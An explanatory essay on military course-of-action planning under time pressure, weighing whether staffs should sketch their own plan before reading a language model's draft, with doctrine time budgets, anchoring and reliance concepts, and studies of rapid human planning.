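# Drafting military courses of action before consulting a language model when planning time is short

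## How staffs develop courses of action, and what anchoring is

A course of action, or COA, is one possible way for a military force to accomplish a mission. It usually consists of a sketch on a map and a short statement of who does what, when, where and why. In the US Army, the commander's staff drafts one or more COAs, tests them against the enemy's likely reactions and recommends one to the commander, who decides. Drafting has traditionally taken hours, but a large language model, the kind of AI that generates text from written instructions, can now produce a draft in seconds. The DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory described one such system, COA-GPT, in *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). The laboratory took COA-GPT to a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. It aims to compress planning timelines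 "from days or hours to seconds".

A plans officer with a tool like this and a short deadline can sketch a plan with the team before consulting the model, or ask the model first and fix its draft. Asking the model first looks faster, and the staff still reviews everything before it reaches the commander. The worry is that people who start from somebody else's draft tend to finish near it, even when the draft is poor. How much time the staff should spend guarding against this depends partly on where drafting falls in the planning process and on what the staff builds from the draft.

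### The planning process

The military decision-making process, or MDMP, is the Army's method for turning a mission into an order. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) divides it into seven steps:

1. Receipt of mission. The headquarters alerts its staff, gathers maps and the higher headquarters' order, and works out how much time it has. It sends subordinate units a warning order, a short notice that lets them begin preparing.
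2. Mission analysis. The staff studies the higher order, the enemy, the terrain and its own forces, and settles what the unit has to do and why. The commander then gives planning guidance, which can name COAs to examine and rule others out.
3. COA development. The staff generates COAs and turns each into a sketch and a statement.
4. COA analysis, better known as wargaming. The staff plays each COA through against the enemy's likely moves to find out where it breaks.
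5. COA comparison. The staff scores the COAs that survive against criteria the commander has approved.
6. COA approval. The commander picks one, changes one, or sends the staff back to work.
7. Orders production, dissemination and transition. The staff writes and issues the order and hands the plan to the people who will run the operation.

The U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), a dedicated planning manual, has since replaced the older chapters used for that account, but the seven steps are the same. Staffs repeat steps as they learn more. Units with very little planning time often omit steps, both on real operations and at the Army's training centers, according to *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a handbook from the Center for Army Lessons Learned.

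Headquarters that command forces from several services use the joint planning process, which matches the Army's military decision-making process almost step for step. It starts with planning initiation instead of receipt of mission, followed by mission analysis, course of action (COA) development, COA analysis and wargaming, COA comparison, COA approval, and plan or order development. According to *Joint Planning Process (JPP)*, a summary from the commercial publisher The Lightning Press, a joint staff may work on these steps simultaneously in a crisis. That complicates the choice of whether to draft before consulting a model a little, since planners may be drafting COAs while colleagues are still analyzing the mission, and any draft made then, by people or by a model, is based on an incomplete analysis.

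The choice between drafting first and asking first belongs mainly to step 3, but models are also starting to be used earlier. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment at the Army's Command and General Staff College that compared a two-student team using AI agents with a conventional staff of 14 students in step 2. If a model has already written the mission analysis, a COA that the staff then drafts by hand is independent of the model's plan but still relies on the model's description of the problem.

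### What a course of action has to pass

In an invented example, a division orders one of its brigades to seize a ridge on the far side of a river by the following night. The brigade has three battalions of three companies each, and enough bridging equipment for only one of two candidate crossing sites. At the northern site, the enemy has blown up the highway bridge, but the banks are firm and a good road leads to the ridge. Two enemy companies cover this site. The southern site, nine kilometers downstream, has soft banks and a farm track, and only one enemy company watches it.

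The staff draws up two schemes. In the first, two battalions force a crossing at the highway behind smoke and artillery, and the third follows them over and takes the ridge. In the second, one battalion pretends to attack at the highway while engineers bridge the river in the south. Another battalion secures the far bank there, and the third passes through it and attacks the ridge from the side.

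The U.S. Army considers a COA valid only if it is feasible, acceptable, suitable, distinguishable and complete. A COA is feasible if the unit can carry it out with the resources it has. To judge this, planners start with rough historical ratios of strength, such as about three attackers to one defender for a deliberate attack, though the Army warns that such comparisons are "subjective at best". A brigade staff counts in companies, so the northern crossing needs six companies against two defending, and the southern crossing needs three against one. The brigade can manage either, but a plan to bridge both sites at once would not be feasible because the brigade can bridge only one.

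An acceptable COA is worth its likely losses or risks. The northern scheme could fail this test if the commander expects too many deaths at the highway site. A suitable COA solves the unit's actual problem legally and ethically. A crossing that leaves the brigade on the far bank with no way to reach the ridge would be unsuitable. A complete COA covers the critical parts of the job from start to finish, including, in this case, who guards the bridge once the last battalion has crossed.

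A COA is distinguishable if it differs significantly from the others. Crossing at the highway at midnight and crossing there at four in the morning with a different battalion in front count as one COA. Staffs can apply the other four tests to a single draft, but this one requires a second COA for comparison.

A COA can also pass all five tests without being the best choice. Marine Corps University's *5-13 Pos Eval Criteria*, a training page, separates these tests from the criteria that the commander picks, such as speed, casualties or ease of supply. Staffs use the tests to screen out invalid COAs, and the commander's criteria are then used to choose among the rest. Both river schemes might be valid while one is clearly better, but a staff that has drawn only one of them can't learn that from the tests.

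To guard against bias when staffs compare COAs, the Army tells them to develop the commander's criteria during or right after mission analysis, before anyone analyzes a COA, so that nobody can tailor the criteria to a favorite. This helps only with options that someone has proposed. When time is severely short, the Army also lets the commander order a single COA, often an intuitive one based on the commander's experience. This saves more time than any other shortcut in the guide, but it removes the comparison. The same time pressure that makes a model's draft attractive therefore also leaves the staff with no other COA to compare it with.

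### Why the headquarters gets only a third of the time

Under the one-third/two-thirds rule, a headquarters uses at most a third of the available time for its own planning and leaves the rest to subordinate units. Its planning time runs from when it receives its order to when it issues its own.

Each level below applies the same rule. If the brigade has 24 hours before the crossing begins, it takes 8 and leaves its battalions 16. A battalion then takes a little over 5 hours and leaves its companies about 10 hours and 40 minutes. The companies take a third of that, which leaves each platoon roughly 7 hours. If the brigade runs an hour late and everyone below still keeps to the rule, the platoon loses just under half an hour. If the battalion and company instead take the hours they had planned on, the platoon loses the full hour.

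Warning orders let subordinates start early on whatever they can, but much of their work is physical and depends on the details of the order. In the river example, engineers have to bring the bridging forward to one site or the other, scouts have to look at the banks, and infantry have to practice loading boats in the dark. The U.S. Army's *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* lists other things small units rehearse while their leaders plan, including medical evacuation and the drill for first contact with the enemy. A language model may help a company commander write an order, but it does not speed up this physical work.

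One objection to the whole question comes from Denzel (2026), who contended in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* that in the age of AI a headquarters' scarcest resource is no longer time but "the willingness to say no". If so, the case for an independent draft is stronger, because a staff with its own plan probably finds it easier to refuse the model's. But the claim about time holds better for the headquarters than for the units below it. An hour that the brigade staff spends drafting by hand is still an hour that the platoons might have had, unless the staff finds that hour within its own third of the available time.

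### Anchoring and reliance

Anchoring is the tendency of a first proposal to influence later judgment, even when there is reason to move away from it. The order in which staffs build a course of action shows how this could happen in planning. After laying out the situation, planners choose the decisive operation, which is the action that directly accomplishes the mission, and then the actions that set up its success. Next they assign combat power to the decisive operation and work backward, dividing what is left among the other actions. They then plan intelligence, artillery, supply, boundaries and headquarters around these decisions. Planners therefore choose the decisive operation near the beginning, and nearly everything they add later supports it.

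A model's draft arrives with all of this already filled in. Suppose the model puts the brigade's main effort, the force whose task matters most to success, at the highway crossing in the north. This is sensible because the road is better there. Then the intelligence officer reports that a third enemy company is moving to cover the site. At a ratio of three attackers to one defender, the crossing now needs nine companies, which is all the brigade has. The staff adds to the artillery plan, lengthens the smoke screen and asks the division for helicopters. These changes are reasonable, but they all keep the crossing in the north. The staff has not considered the southern site because no one has drawn up a course of action that uses it.

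Staffs can anchor without a language model. A commander's guidance can anchor them, and is partly meant to, and so can a confident major who sketches the first plan. A staff that drafts by hand may also anchor on its own first idea. The Army seems to allow for this when it tells planners to sketch in a format that is easy to change and to use icons they can physically move, because the first arrangement of forces is never the last. A model adds a finished-looking plan at the very start, which the whole staff may read before anyone has formed a view. That plan plausibly anchors them more strongly than a colleague's half-drawn sketch would, but this is a guess based on how staffs work, not a finding.

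Anchoring describes how people reach a judgment, while overreliance and underreliance describe how the judgment turns out when the proposal comes from an AI. Overreliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, as when the brigade crosses at the highway although the southern site was better. Underreliance is rejecting AI advice that is right, as would happen if the model had proposed the southern site and the staff had dismissed it because brigades normally follow the road. Anchoring on a model's draft does no harm when the draft is good, and a staff can over-rely on a model without anchoring, for instance by passing its draft along unread.

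The distinction matters because a remedy for accepting advice too readily can make people cling to their own first answer. A cognitive forcing function is a step built into a task that makes people think before they accept advice, and the standard example is recording one's own answer first. An officer who has written down a plan for a southern crossing can compare it with the model's plan for a northern one, but may also defend the southern crossing out of pride.

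### Three orders of work

Staffs can combine their own drafting with a model's in three main ways.

In the staff-first approach, the staff writes down its own COA before anyone asks a model for one. The written COA needs to include at least the crossing site, the main effort, the sequence and the reason for each, because a vague sense that the south looked promising is easy to give up once a polished alternative appears.

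In the model-first approach, a planner gives the model the results of mission analysis, the model drafts a COA, and the staff corrects and develops it. The staff can ask for several COAs and reject all of them, but the first crossing site it sees is the one in the model's draft.

In the remaining order, staff-first with a withheld model draft, one person gives the model the mission analysis when COA development begins, but the staff does not see the result until it has recorded its own COA. The model needs only seconds, so this saves little time, but it lets somebody check the draft for impossible movements or nonexistent units while the others are still working. It also keeps either draft from influencing the other. A planner who turns to the model only after sketching a southern crossing may well describe that sketch in the request, get back a more detailed southern crossing, and mistake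 it for an independent second opinion.

Staffs already have something close to this arrangement without AI. When a commander wants several COAs, the Army lets the staff split into teams that each develop a different one. This is faster than having everyone work on each COA in turn, but expertise is uneven across the teams, and none of them knows what the others are doing. Withholding a model's draft is meant to keep the staff unaware of it in the same way. That separation is hard to arrange in a small headquarters, where the officer who knows how to run the model is quite likely the one who should be drafting the staff's own COA.

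## What doctrine allows in hours

A brigade with 24 hours until a river crossing has 8 hours for its own planning, and US Army doctrine gives about 96 minutes of that to developing courses of action. Pitts (2025) reported in *Planning* that Field Manual 5-0, the Army's planning manual, proposes 30 percent of available time for mission analysis and 20 percent for developing courses of action. Those percentages come from the May 2022 edition, so a staff should check them against the 2024 edition before building a schedule on them.

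The U.S. Army's 2020 staff guide allots 30 percent of planning time to mission analysis, 20 percent to COA development, 30 percent to COA analysis, comparison and approval together, and 20 percent to producing the order. The Army applies these percentages to the headquarters' own third of the available time. With 48 hours to go, for example, it allows at most 3 hours and 12 minutes for COA development, which is a fifth of 16 hours. If the percentages applied to all of the brigade's 24 hours, it would have nearly five hours for drafting, but the battalions would get their order just as the crossing began.

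### The time budget

The table below gives times in hours and minutes. The Army publishes the rows for 8, 24, 48, 72 and 96 hours, and rounds the 8-hour row down slightly. The rows for 6 and 12 hours are additions that use the same arithmetic. The last column follows another Army suggestion, to set aside a quarter of the time for surprises before dividing the rest.

| Time before execution | Headquarters' share | Mission analysis | COA development | COA analysis, comparison and approval | Orders production | COA development with a quarter held back |
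|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 2:00 | 0:36 | 0:24 | 0:36 | 0:24 | 0:18 |
| 8 hours | 2:30 | 0:45 | 0:30 | 0:45 | 0:30 | 0:23 |
| 12 hours | 4:00 | 1:12 | 0:48 | 1:12 | 0:48 | 0:36 |
| 24 hours | 8:00 | 2:24 | 1:36 | 2:24 | 1:36 | 1:12 |
| 48 hours | 16:00 | 4:48 | 3:12 | 4:48 | 3:12 | 2:24 |
| 72 hours | 24:00 | 7:12 | 4:48 | 7:12 | 4:48 | 3:36 |
| 96 hours | 32:00 | 9:36 | 6:24 | 9:36 | 6:24 | 4:48 |

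Suppose the division's order reaches the brigade at 8:00 p.m. and the crossing starts at 8:00 p.m. the next day. The staff finishes mission analysis at 10:24 p.m. and drafts COAs until midnight. It then wargames and compares them, gets the commander's approval by 2:24 a.m., and issues the order at 4:00 a.m.

Even that schedule is optimistic. It has no line for receipt of mission, so the minutes the staff spends waking people, finding maps and sending the first warning order come out of mission analysis. Elsewhere in the same guide, the Army suggests 15 to 20 percent of planning time for COA development. The low end gives the brigade 72 minutes, or 54 if it also holds back a quarter of its time. An order at 4:00 in the morning is awkward too. If the commander wants to brief it in person, the battalion commanders have to travel there and back, and the Army expects the staff to adjust the schedule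 for this.

The Army suggests that headquarters without dedicated planners leave three to four hours between steps so that officers can keep up with their other work. Two such gaps would take 6 to 8 of the brigade's 8 hours, so the advice suits a headquarters with days to plan. On a 24-hour timeline, the people drafting COAs are probably also helping to run the brigade's operations that night.

All of COA development, from comparing combat power to finishing the sketch and statement, has to fit into the time in the table. A team that builds two COAs one after the other has 48 minutes for each when the brigade has 24 hours, and 12 minutes for each when it has 6 hours.

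A rough sketch can take less time than that. Pitts watched a battalion carry out a poor plan to seize an airfield, then gave its commander and staff time in the review to draw the plan they wished they had used. They produced a workable COA in 15 minutes, which is about a sixth of the drafting time on a 24-hour timeline and well over half of it on a 6-hour one. A staff facing a new problem would probably need longer, since this one had just fought over the ground and knew what had gone wrong.

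### Shortening the process

The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (FM 6-0, 2014) gives the standard advice on saving time, and the 2020 staff guide repeats it almost word for word. Under this advice, a unit must master the full process before it can shorten it. FM 5-0 has since replaced the planning chapters of FM 6-0.

A commander can save time by taking a larger part in planning. A commander who works with the planners can choose a COA on the spot instead of waiting for a detailed briefing. Frequent small changes to the guidance can use up the time saved, because the staff has to keep adjusting the plan. Planners may also think less independently, since those who have heard the commander talk through the highway crossing will probably draw that option. Some staffs never get the benefit of an involved commander, and Pitts lists absent commanders and thin guidance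 among the common causes of bad plans.

Developing fewer COAs saves time in both drafting and wargaming, because the staff has to wargame each one. On the 24-hour timeline, a brigade has 2 hours and 24 minutes to analyze, compare and approve its COAs. That leaves at most 72 minutes to analyze each of two COAs, or 48 minutes for each of three. A language model can supply another COA in seconds, but the staff still has to wargame it within the same 2 hours and 24 minutes.

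Parallel planning means subordinate units plan at nearly the same time as their headquarters. It doesn't shorten the brigade's own work, but a delay there does less harm to the units below. Ideally, a headquarters sends one warning order when it receives the mission, another after mission analysis and a third when the commander approves a COA. The Army tells hurried staffs to send these by voice and follow up in writing, since a spoken warning now saves more time than a written one in an hour. In the river example, the engineers learn where to build the bridge from the third warning order, at about 2:24 in the morning. If the staff spends 15 extra minutes drafting and doesn't make up the time, the engineers find out at 2:39.

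The Army also recommends planning in real time with the headquarters above and below, and posting liaison officers to the higher headquarters to get news early. The Marine Corps Association's *Planning the Battalion Attack* advises planners to analyze the mission and the enemy at the same time whenever they can.

FM 6-0 suggests that a staff could use any time it saves to refine the plan, run a more thorough wargame, prepare for what might happen next, rehearse, or give subordinate units more time. If a model saves the brigade an hour, using part of that hour to write an independent draft leaves less time for these other uses.

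### When the commander directs the course of action

When the commander orders a single COA, the goal becomes an acceptable plan in the time available. The commander picks the officers needed to draft it, normally including those for intelligence, operations, plans, artillery and engineering. This group quickly develops a flexible COA with branches, which are prepared variations on the plan. The commander then wargames it mentally and gives it to the staff to refine. If there isn't time for that, the commander may choose the COA alone and tell the staff.

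A COA chosen by the commander anchors the staff much as a model's draft does, because the staff starts with a single proposal to improve. This is an inference from the procedure, since the Army presents the directed COA as a way to save time and does not discuss anchoring. The effect is probably weaker if the commander only limits the staff to one COA and lets the drafting group decide what goes into it.

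A staff has good reasons to accept this anchor and still be wary of a model's. The commander is responsible for the result, has usually seen more operations than anyone else in the headquarters, and can explain the reasons for the plan. But Pitts points out that commanders may lack experience of the particular terrain, formation or mission, and describes planners bringing habits from long-range desert fighting to the close country around Hohenfels. A staff is also likely to find it harder to argue with its commander than with software.

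Time pressure can also remove an earlier chance for independent thought. When a problem is hard to define, the Army encourages staffs to begin with what it calls design. Before anyone drafts a COA, a group, typically with a core of six to nine people, works out what is wrong, what the commander wants to change and broadly how to change it. Commanders may skip design when time is short or the problem is straightforward. A hurried staff can therefore reach detailed planning without having written down its own view, and then receive a single COA to refine.

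On the shortest timelines, doctrine already leaves out most of the staff's independent drafting, whether or not anyone uses AI. The commander's independent view is still worth protecting, and writing down the crossing site, the main effort and the reason before reading a model's draft takes only a few minutes. If the commander reads the draft first and then directs a COA that resembles it, the staff receives the model's plan on the commander's authority and may not know where it came from.

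### Joint headquarters

Joint headquarters do deliberate planning for situations that might arise and crisis planning for ones that already have. Deliberate planning typically takes months. In a crisis, the deadline depends on events and on orders from above, and may be only days or hours away. There appears to be no joint equivalent of the Army's table of hours, so a joint staff has to work out its drafting time case by case. If a joint headquarters with ten days' notice adopted the Army's percentages, it would have 80 hours for its own planning, including 16 for COA development. With 24 hours' notice, it would have 96 minutes for COA development, the same as the brigade, and probably more organizations to consult.

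Joint planners are in one respect better placed to form their own view first. According to an older doctrine reading from the U.S. Army Sergeants Major Academy, the commander and staff develop an operational approach during planning initiation, the first step of the joint process, before they develop any COA. The operational approach broadly describes how the force could get from the present situation to the one it wants. It is too general to determine where a brigade should cross a river, but it gives planners a written document to compare with a model's proposal.

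In deliberate planning, a staff has ample time to finish mission analysis, and even to spend a day drafting independently, before it consults a model. Crisis planning is harder because someone in one cell may ask a model for courses of action while colleagues in another are still analyzing the mission. A rule that the staff drafts first would have to cover every cell.

### The Marine Corps' six hours

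Marine expeditionary units, which typically deploy aboard Navy ships, use the rapid response planning process to plan certain missions and begin carrying them out within six hours. According to The Lightning Press' *R2P2 Rapid Response Planning Process*, it follows the same steps as the ordinary Marine process: problem framing, course of action (COA) development, wargaming, comparison and decision, orders development, and transition. Marines still train for it. *15th MEU Conducts Rapid Response Planning Process Primer* (Twaddell, 2025) shows officers in California discussing COAs for a humanitarian relief scenario.

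When an order arrives, a crisis action team meets for a shortened mission analysis. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Rapid Planning for the Maritime Component Commander* (2013) calls the commander's initial planning guidance the main product of this meeting. The commander takes part personally so that developing courses of action brings no major surprises, but planners still have room to work out the operation. The guidance gives the Marines an early statement of human judgment, but that judgment is mostly the commander's, and the staff receives it before anyone drafts a course of action.

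The six hours run until the mission begins, so they must also cover preparation by the troops who will carry it out. Under the Army's rule, the headquarters would get two of those hours, including 24 minutes for COA development. The Marines set their own time limits for each step and don't have to follow that split, but they have the same six hours.

Staffs can plan in hours largely because they prepare beforehand. The 11th Marine Expeditionary Unit describes the process as highly dependent on standing operating procedures, the written routines a unit uses for recurring tasks. Staffs practice these until the steps are automatic, and they adapt general products for a baseline mission instead of starting from nothing. The Lightning Press cautions that other units usually do better at rapid planning when the mission is routine and they have trained for it.

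Marines can do much of their independent drafting before the crisis starts. A unit that has rehearsed evacuating an embassy already has a human plan, and could compare a model's draft with it in minutes. An Army brigade could prepare in the same way for river crossings. This moves the drafting into training, when time is less scarce. Planners can still anchor on a rehearsed plan, though, and it may mislead them when a new mission only looks like the one they practiced.

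### Whether headquarters keep to their third

There is little direct evidence that headquarters take more than their third of the planning time. Pitts gives the clearest account. The staffs he observed had always just formed and were going through the full process for the first or second time. They lacked planning procedures and templates, complained about the process and tried to shorten it. Pitts writes that these weaknesses "consistently denied subordinate echelons their two-thirds of the time".

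This is one experienced trainer's judgment, not backed by a count of staffs or a record of how late their orders were. Newly formed staffs at a training center probably overrun more often than practiced ones, so it would be wrong to apply "consistently" to the whole Army. But inexperienced staffs may be the most likely to want a model's help.

Other observers describe shortages of time without showing that orders were late. Most of the trainers behind *Military Decisionmaking Process*, the Army lessons-learned handbook, thought that skipping whole steps to meet a short deadline was wrong and often harmed the mission, but a staff that skips steps may still issue its order on time. *Integración de la Inteligencia Artificial en la planificación*, an article in favor of using AI in planning, attributes part of the shortage to the planning process, which often takes longer than the situation allows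 and so limits how many enemy and friendly actions a staff can explore.

At division level, the difficulty may be getting enough of the staff to review courses of action (COAs). The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026) draws on observers who watch division staffs in large exercises. It reports that plans officers usually develop COAs in a daily meeting, and that the rest of the staff may not give the work enough time or scrutiny. In the routine it describes, another meeting supports the commander's approval, and daily orders then turn approved plans into instructions. An independent draft at a division might come from only a handful of people.

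If an independent draft makes a brigade's order late, its companies and platoons lose some of their planning time and may be poorly prepared to cope. In its guide to rapid company and platoon planning, the U.S. Army acknowledges that its courses rarely train lieutenants and sergeants to plan under significant time constraints. A staff that already struggles to finish on time should therefore set a fixed time limit for its draft and keep to it.

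### Where a staff could put its own draft

Mission analysis is a poor step to shorten. The Army calls it the most important step because later planning cannot make up for a problem the staff hasn't understood, and Pitts complains that staffs already rush through it to get to COAs. Done well, it also gives some protection against anchoring without extra drafting. In Pitts's example of a river crossing, a good staff asks where the river is narrow enough, where the approaches are solid and where the unit cannot cross at all. A brigade staff that has answered these questions will have the southern site on its map before a model proposes the highway.

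The commander could write a short independent draft while the staff analyzes the mission. The lessons-learned handbook calls for commanders to do their own analysis at this stage, which helps them assess the staff's work quickly. Adding a crossing site, a main effort and a reason to that analysis would take little longer. This would take none of the staff's time, but the commander may have little to spare. The commander would also have to keep the draft private until the staff had written its own, or it would work like a directed COA.

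A staff draft fits most naturally at the start of COA development. In the river example, planners could work without the model from 10:24 until about 10:45 while one officer runs it and withholds the result. If the staff would have developed a COA by hand anyway, this mostly changes the order of the work. If it had planned only to refine the model's draft, it would have 20 fewer minutes to do so. Those 20 minutes would be more than 40 percent of the time for COA development on a 12-hour timeline, and nearly all of it on a 6-hour one. A hurried staff would have to limit its draft to a few lines of text and an arrow on a map.

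A larger headquarters can save time by having one team draft by hand while another works from the model's proposal. But if there is only one engineer, that officer can't judge bridging sites for both teams without carrying ideas between them.

The wargame is too late for the staff to draw its own COA, because by then it has read the model's draft and anything it draws is no longer independent. Drawing an extra COA at that hour would also take time from testing the plan the brigade is about to carry out. There is little time to spare, since the brigade's wargame would run from midnight, and Pitts describes wargames held in the dead of night, with tired officers answering "no change" as each event comes up.

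## Studies of people planning fast without AI

A brigade staff with 24 hours until a river crossing might spare 20 minutes to draft its own course of action before reading a model's, and a joint staff in a slower crisis might spare an hour. A draft made that quickly only has to be good enough that a disagreement with the model is worth looking into, which is a lower standard than being good enough to fight from. If the staff sketches a southern crossing that its own engineers can't bridge, the model's northern crossing is the only option left, and the draft hasn't helped the staff test it.

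No one seems to have tested quick drafts that people write before consulting a language model. The closest evidence comes from research on how experienced people decide under pressure and from trials of shortened planning methods. Nearly all of it predates language models.

### Recognition-primed decision-making

The psychologist Gary Klein wanted to know how fire commanders choose what to do when lives are at stake. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), the first chief he interviewed said he didn't make decisions and simply followed protocol.

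Klein proposed that experienced people rarely compare options. A commander recognizes the kind of situation, thinks of an action that usually works in it, and imagines carrying it out. The commander goes ahead if the imagined action works, adjusts it if it nearly works, and looks for another only if it fails. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. Klein (2008) recalled that several researchers had separately reached similar conclusions.

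In the river example, an engineer officer who has bridged rivers before might reject the southern site within a minute, having seen a similar farm track collapse under heavy trucks. In *Strategies of decision making*, Klein (1989) argued that the US Army had come to rely too much on analytical methods and proposed recognition as a better model for most combat situations. If he is right, an experienced planner has a usable COA within minutes, an advantage that a planner who has not seen similar situations lacks.

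### First ideas in chess

Researchers can grade first ideas in chess because experts and computer programs can score every move. In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) found that the first move skilled players thought of was usually a good one. Later work suggests that this depends on how skilled the players are.

In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) gave 92 chess players four positions each. For each position, players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to add alternatives, and four more minutes to work through the consequences and settle on a best move. The experiment repeated an earlier one with 34 players, some of them grandmasters, in which the moves players thought of first were better than those they thought of second, and the second better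 than the third. Time pressure did not hurt the very best players, but the others did better without it.

The 92 players were weaker on average, though still experienced, and their first moves were not reliably better than their later ones. Raab and colleagues conclude that intuitive choices were still no worse than deliberate ones. That conclusion is slightly at odds with their averages, since experts rated first moves made under time pressure at 2.3 and those made without it at 2.9.

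Most staff officers are probably closer to the 92 than to the grandmasters. A strong club player has played many games and learned the result of each, but few majors have planned more than a handful of opposed river crossings, and nearly all of those were exercises.

The players also disagreed with one another, choosing between 11 and 19 different moves as best, depending on the position. If competent people working alone differ this much, a difference between a staff's draft and the model's doesn't prove that the model is wrong. It does give the staff a second option to examine, which they wouldn't have had if they had started from the model's draft.

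### Trials of faster planning

Klein and John Schmitt, a former Marine captain, turned the theory into a staff planning method called the recognition planning model. The commander names a preferred COA while the staff is still working out the mission. The staff then tests it, adds detail, wargames it and writes the order. The staff usually develops no second COA, so it skips the comparison step. If the situation is too unfamiliar for the commander to recognize, the staff searches for options first.

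In 2003, the Army's Battle Command Battle Laboratory at Fort Leavenworth tried the model for two weeks with an improvised brigade staff of retired senior officers and serving officers. The staff trained for two days and then spent five days planning, mostly for offensive operations. Participants estimated that the method took at least 30 percent less time than the standard process. If the standard process took a brigade 8 hours, that would save at least 2 hours and 24 minutes.

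This was weak evidence. The laboratory relied on observation, questionnaires and interviews, and had no second staff planning the same missions the standard way for comparison. The retired senior officers could also draw on far more experience to recognize situations than a typical brigade staff could. One argument from the trial that applies to drafting first was that spending 20 minutes identifying a COA at the start seemed better than spending 10 hours repairing a bad plan later, but no one measured either figure. Participants also noticed that they tended to rush mission analysis to get to the COA, and a staff told to write its own draft before consulting the model might well do the same.

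Peter Thunholm, a Swedish army officer and psychologist, ran stricter tests. He built a variant called Planning Under Time-pressure and compared it with the Swedish Army's standard method, in which staff officers are supposed to develop three courses of action for their own side and at least two for the enemy. Division-level planning groups worked about 20 percent faster with his variant. At that rate, a brigade would finish 8 hours of planning in 6 hours and 40 minutes. The plans were also somewhat bolder and better suited to the situation, while plans made with the standard method followed doctrinal templates too closely.

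*The Planning Under Time pressure model* (Thunholm, 2006) summarizes two experiments testing a planning method that Thunholm developed himself. Participants decided significantly faster with the method and were more confident in their decisions. Plan quality was the same in the first experiment and higher in the second, on what he calls an objective measure. His summary omits the number of participants and the details of the measure.

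People disagree about what counts as a good plan. Thunholm (2000), in *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande*, proposed judging planning methods by six criteria, which he admitted were chosen subjectively. They include the time taken, the clarity of the goal, originality, and how well the plan coordinates different weapons and units. A 20-minute draft could do well on the first three but coordinate weapons and units badly.

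Thunholm's 2003 dissertation became the basis of the Swedish forces' new planning method, according to Swedish Defence University's *He wants to contribute to improving the work of the Armed Forces* (2021). Wallin notes in *Rethinking military planning* that the forces use the method mainly at lower tactical levels.

Researchers got more mixed results with an intuitive version of the Canadian planning process. It beat the standard process on efficiency, workload and the quality of planning products, but participants trusted it less and thought it more likely to lead to serious errors. Confidence in a fast method evidently varies with the people using it, or with how researchers introduce it.

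All these trials compared whole planning processes. Much of the time saved came from developing one COA instead of several, and from involving the commander more closely. The results suggest that a staff can plan around one COA without losing much quality, but they don't show how good that COA was 20 minutes into planning.

In an Australian study, *Constrained Planning and Wargame Performance in Military and Civilian Teams*, Kardos and Chapman (2003) gave two military teams and three civilian teams 20 minutes to plan before each battle in a computer wargame. They filmed and scored the teams' planning, then compared the scores with the ratio of enemy losses to the team's own. The teams' planning was closer to the recognition planning model than to Australian doctrine, but the researchers found no strong link between how a team planned and its results in battle. So teams can produce a plan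 they can fight from in 20 minutes, at least in a simplified game. Since every team had the same 20 minutes, the study can't show how much more planning time would have helped.

### Inexperience and the case for several options

In *Concepts for intuitive and abbreviated planning procedures*, Bryant (2005) reviewed this research for the Canadian forces and recommended choosing a single COA early, then using the wargame to synchronize it rather than judge it. That may be sound advice when an experienced commander chooses the COA. But if a model supplies it, a staff that follows this advice will work on making the model's plan run smoothly and may never ask whether another plan would be better.

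Others defended the longer process. Marr (2001) argued that commanders need analytical planning to have good intuitions later, and that the Army's process helps counteract biases in human decisions. *The 7-Step Model*, a US Army monograph, points out that the Army promotes officers into new positions regardless of their experience and expects to meet unfamiliar enemies. It recommends that junior leaders keep learning the full process, but also recommends adding the recognition planning model to doctrine.

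Thunholm partly agreed with the critics. He wrote in 2000 that even experienced officers are seldom experts at real combat because it is rare, and that no one should exaggerate their ability to recognize a battle and produce a good COA at once. In Pitts's experience as a trainer, young staff officers without maneuver experience don't notice the gaps in their plans and spend too much effort on unimportant parts.

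An inexperienced officer's quick draft may not be trustworthy, but that is a weak reason to start with the model, because an officer who can't pick a good crossing site is unlikely to notice a bad one in the model's draft. The officer may still learn what to ask about the model's choice by first spending ten minutes looking for a place to put a bridge.

Asking a staff for several options doesn't guarantee a real choice. ShadowBox Training's *RPD*, a memoir by Schmitt, describes an unwritten rule that staffs presented the COA they preferred as the middle option. Once, the battalion commander picked the wild option because he thought it would surprise the enemy, and the unit did poorly in the exercise. Two throwaway COAs drafted alongside a favorite would be just as useless for checking a language model.

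Thunholm's method produces real variety with less effort. The commander and the planners each make quick pen sketches of whatever concepts come to mind, then briefly present the ones they like most. He cites research suggesting that setting a problem aside for even 5 to 15 minutes can help people solve it creatively. Four officers sketching at once take no longer than one, and their four rough sketches give the staff more to compare with a model's draft than one carefully worked COA would.

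### The airfield plan

Pitts saw a battalion draw a much better airfield plan in 15 minutes, but it did so after the exercise, which makes this weaker evidence for short drafts than it first appears. The battalion's original plan covered the parachute drop in detail but showed little more for the airfield than a route from the drop zones and a circle around the objective. Once the fight began, the commander couldn't control it or estimate how much of the airfield his troops had cleared.

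The original planners were graduates of the Army's career course and staff college, and an experienced commander had approved their work. They had written the order weeks earlier, so they had not been short of time. The case shows that a long planning period can produce a poor plan, and that a staff can write down the essentials of a better one very quickly.

The exercise is much weaker evidence of what the same staff could have drawn in 15 minutes before the battle. When they redrew the plan, they knew the ground and what had gone wrong. A trainer who had just watched them fail had also told them to redraw it, which directed their attention to the plan. A brigade drafting before a river crossing has none of this help. Pitts himself judged the new plan better, and no one tested it by fighting the battle again. The exercise suggests that a staff can write down a good idea in 15 minutes once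 someone has thought of it.

### Anchoring on one's own first idea

In Thunholm's experiments, which involved no AI, 90 percent of participants committed to a course of action before the method called for a decision. A staff that drafts first may therefore become anchored on its own plan instead of the model's.

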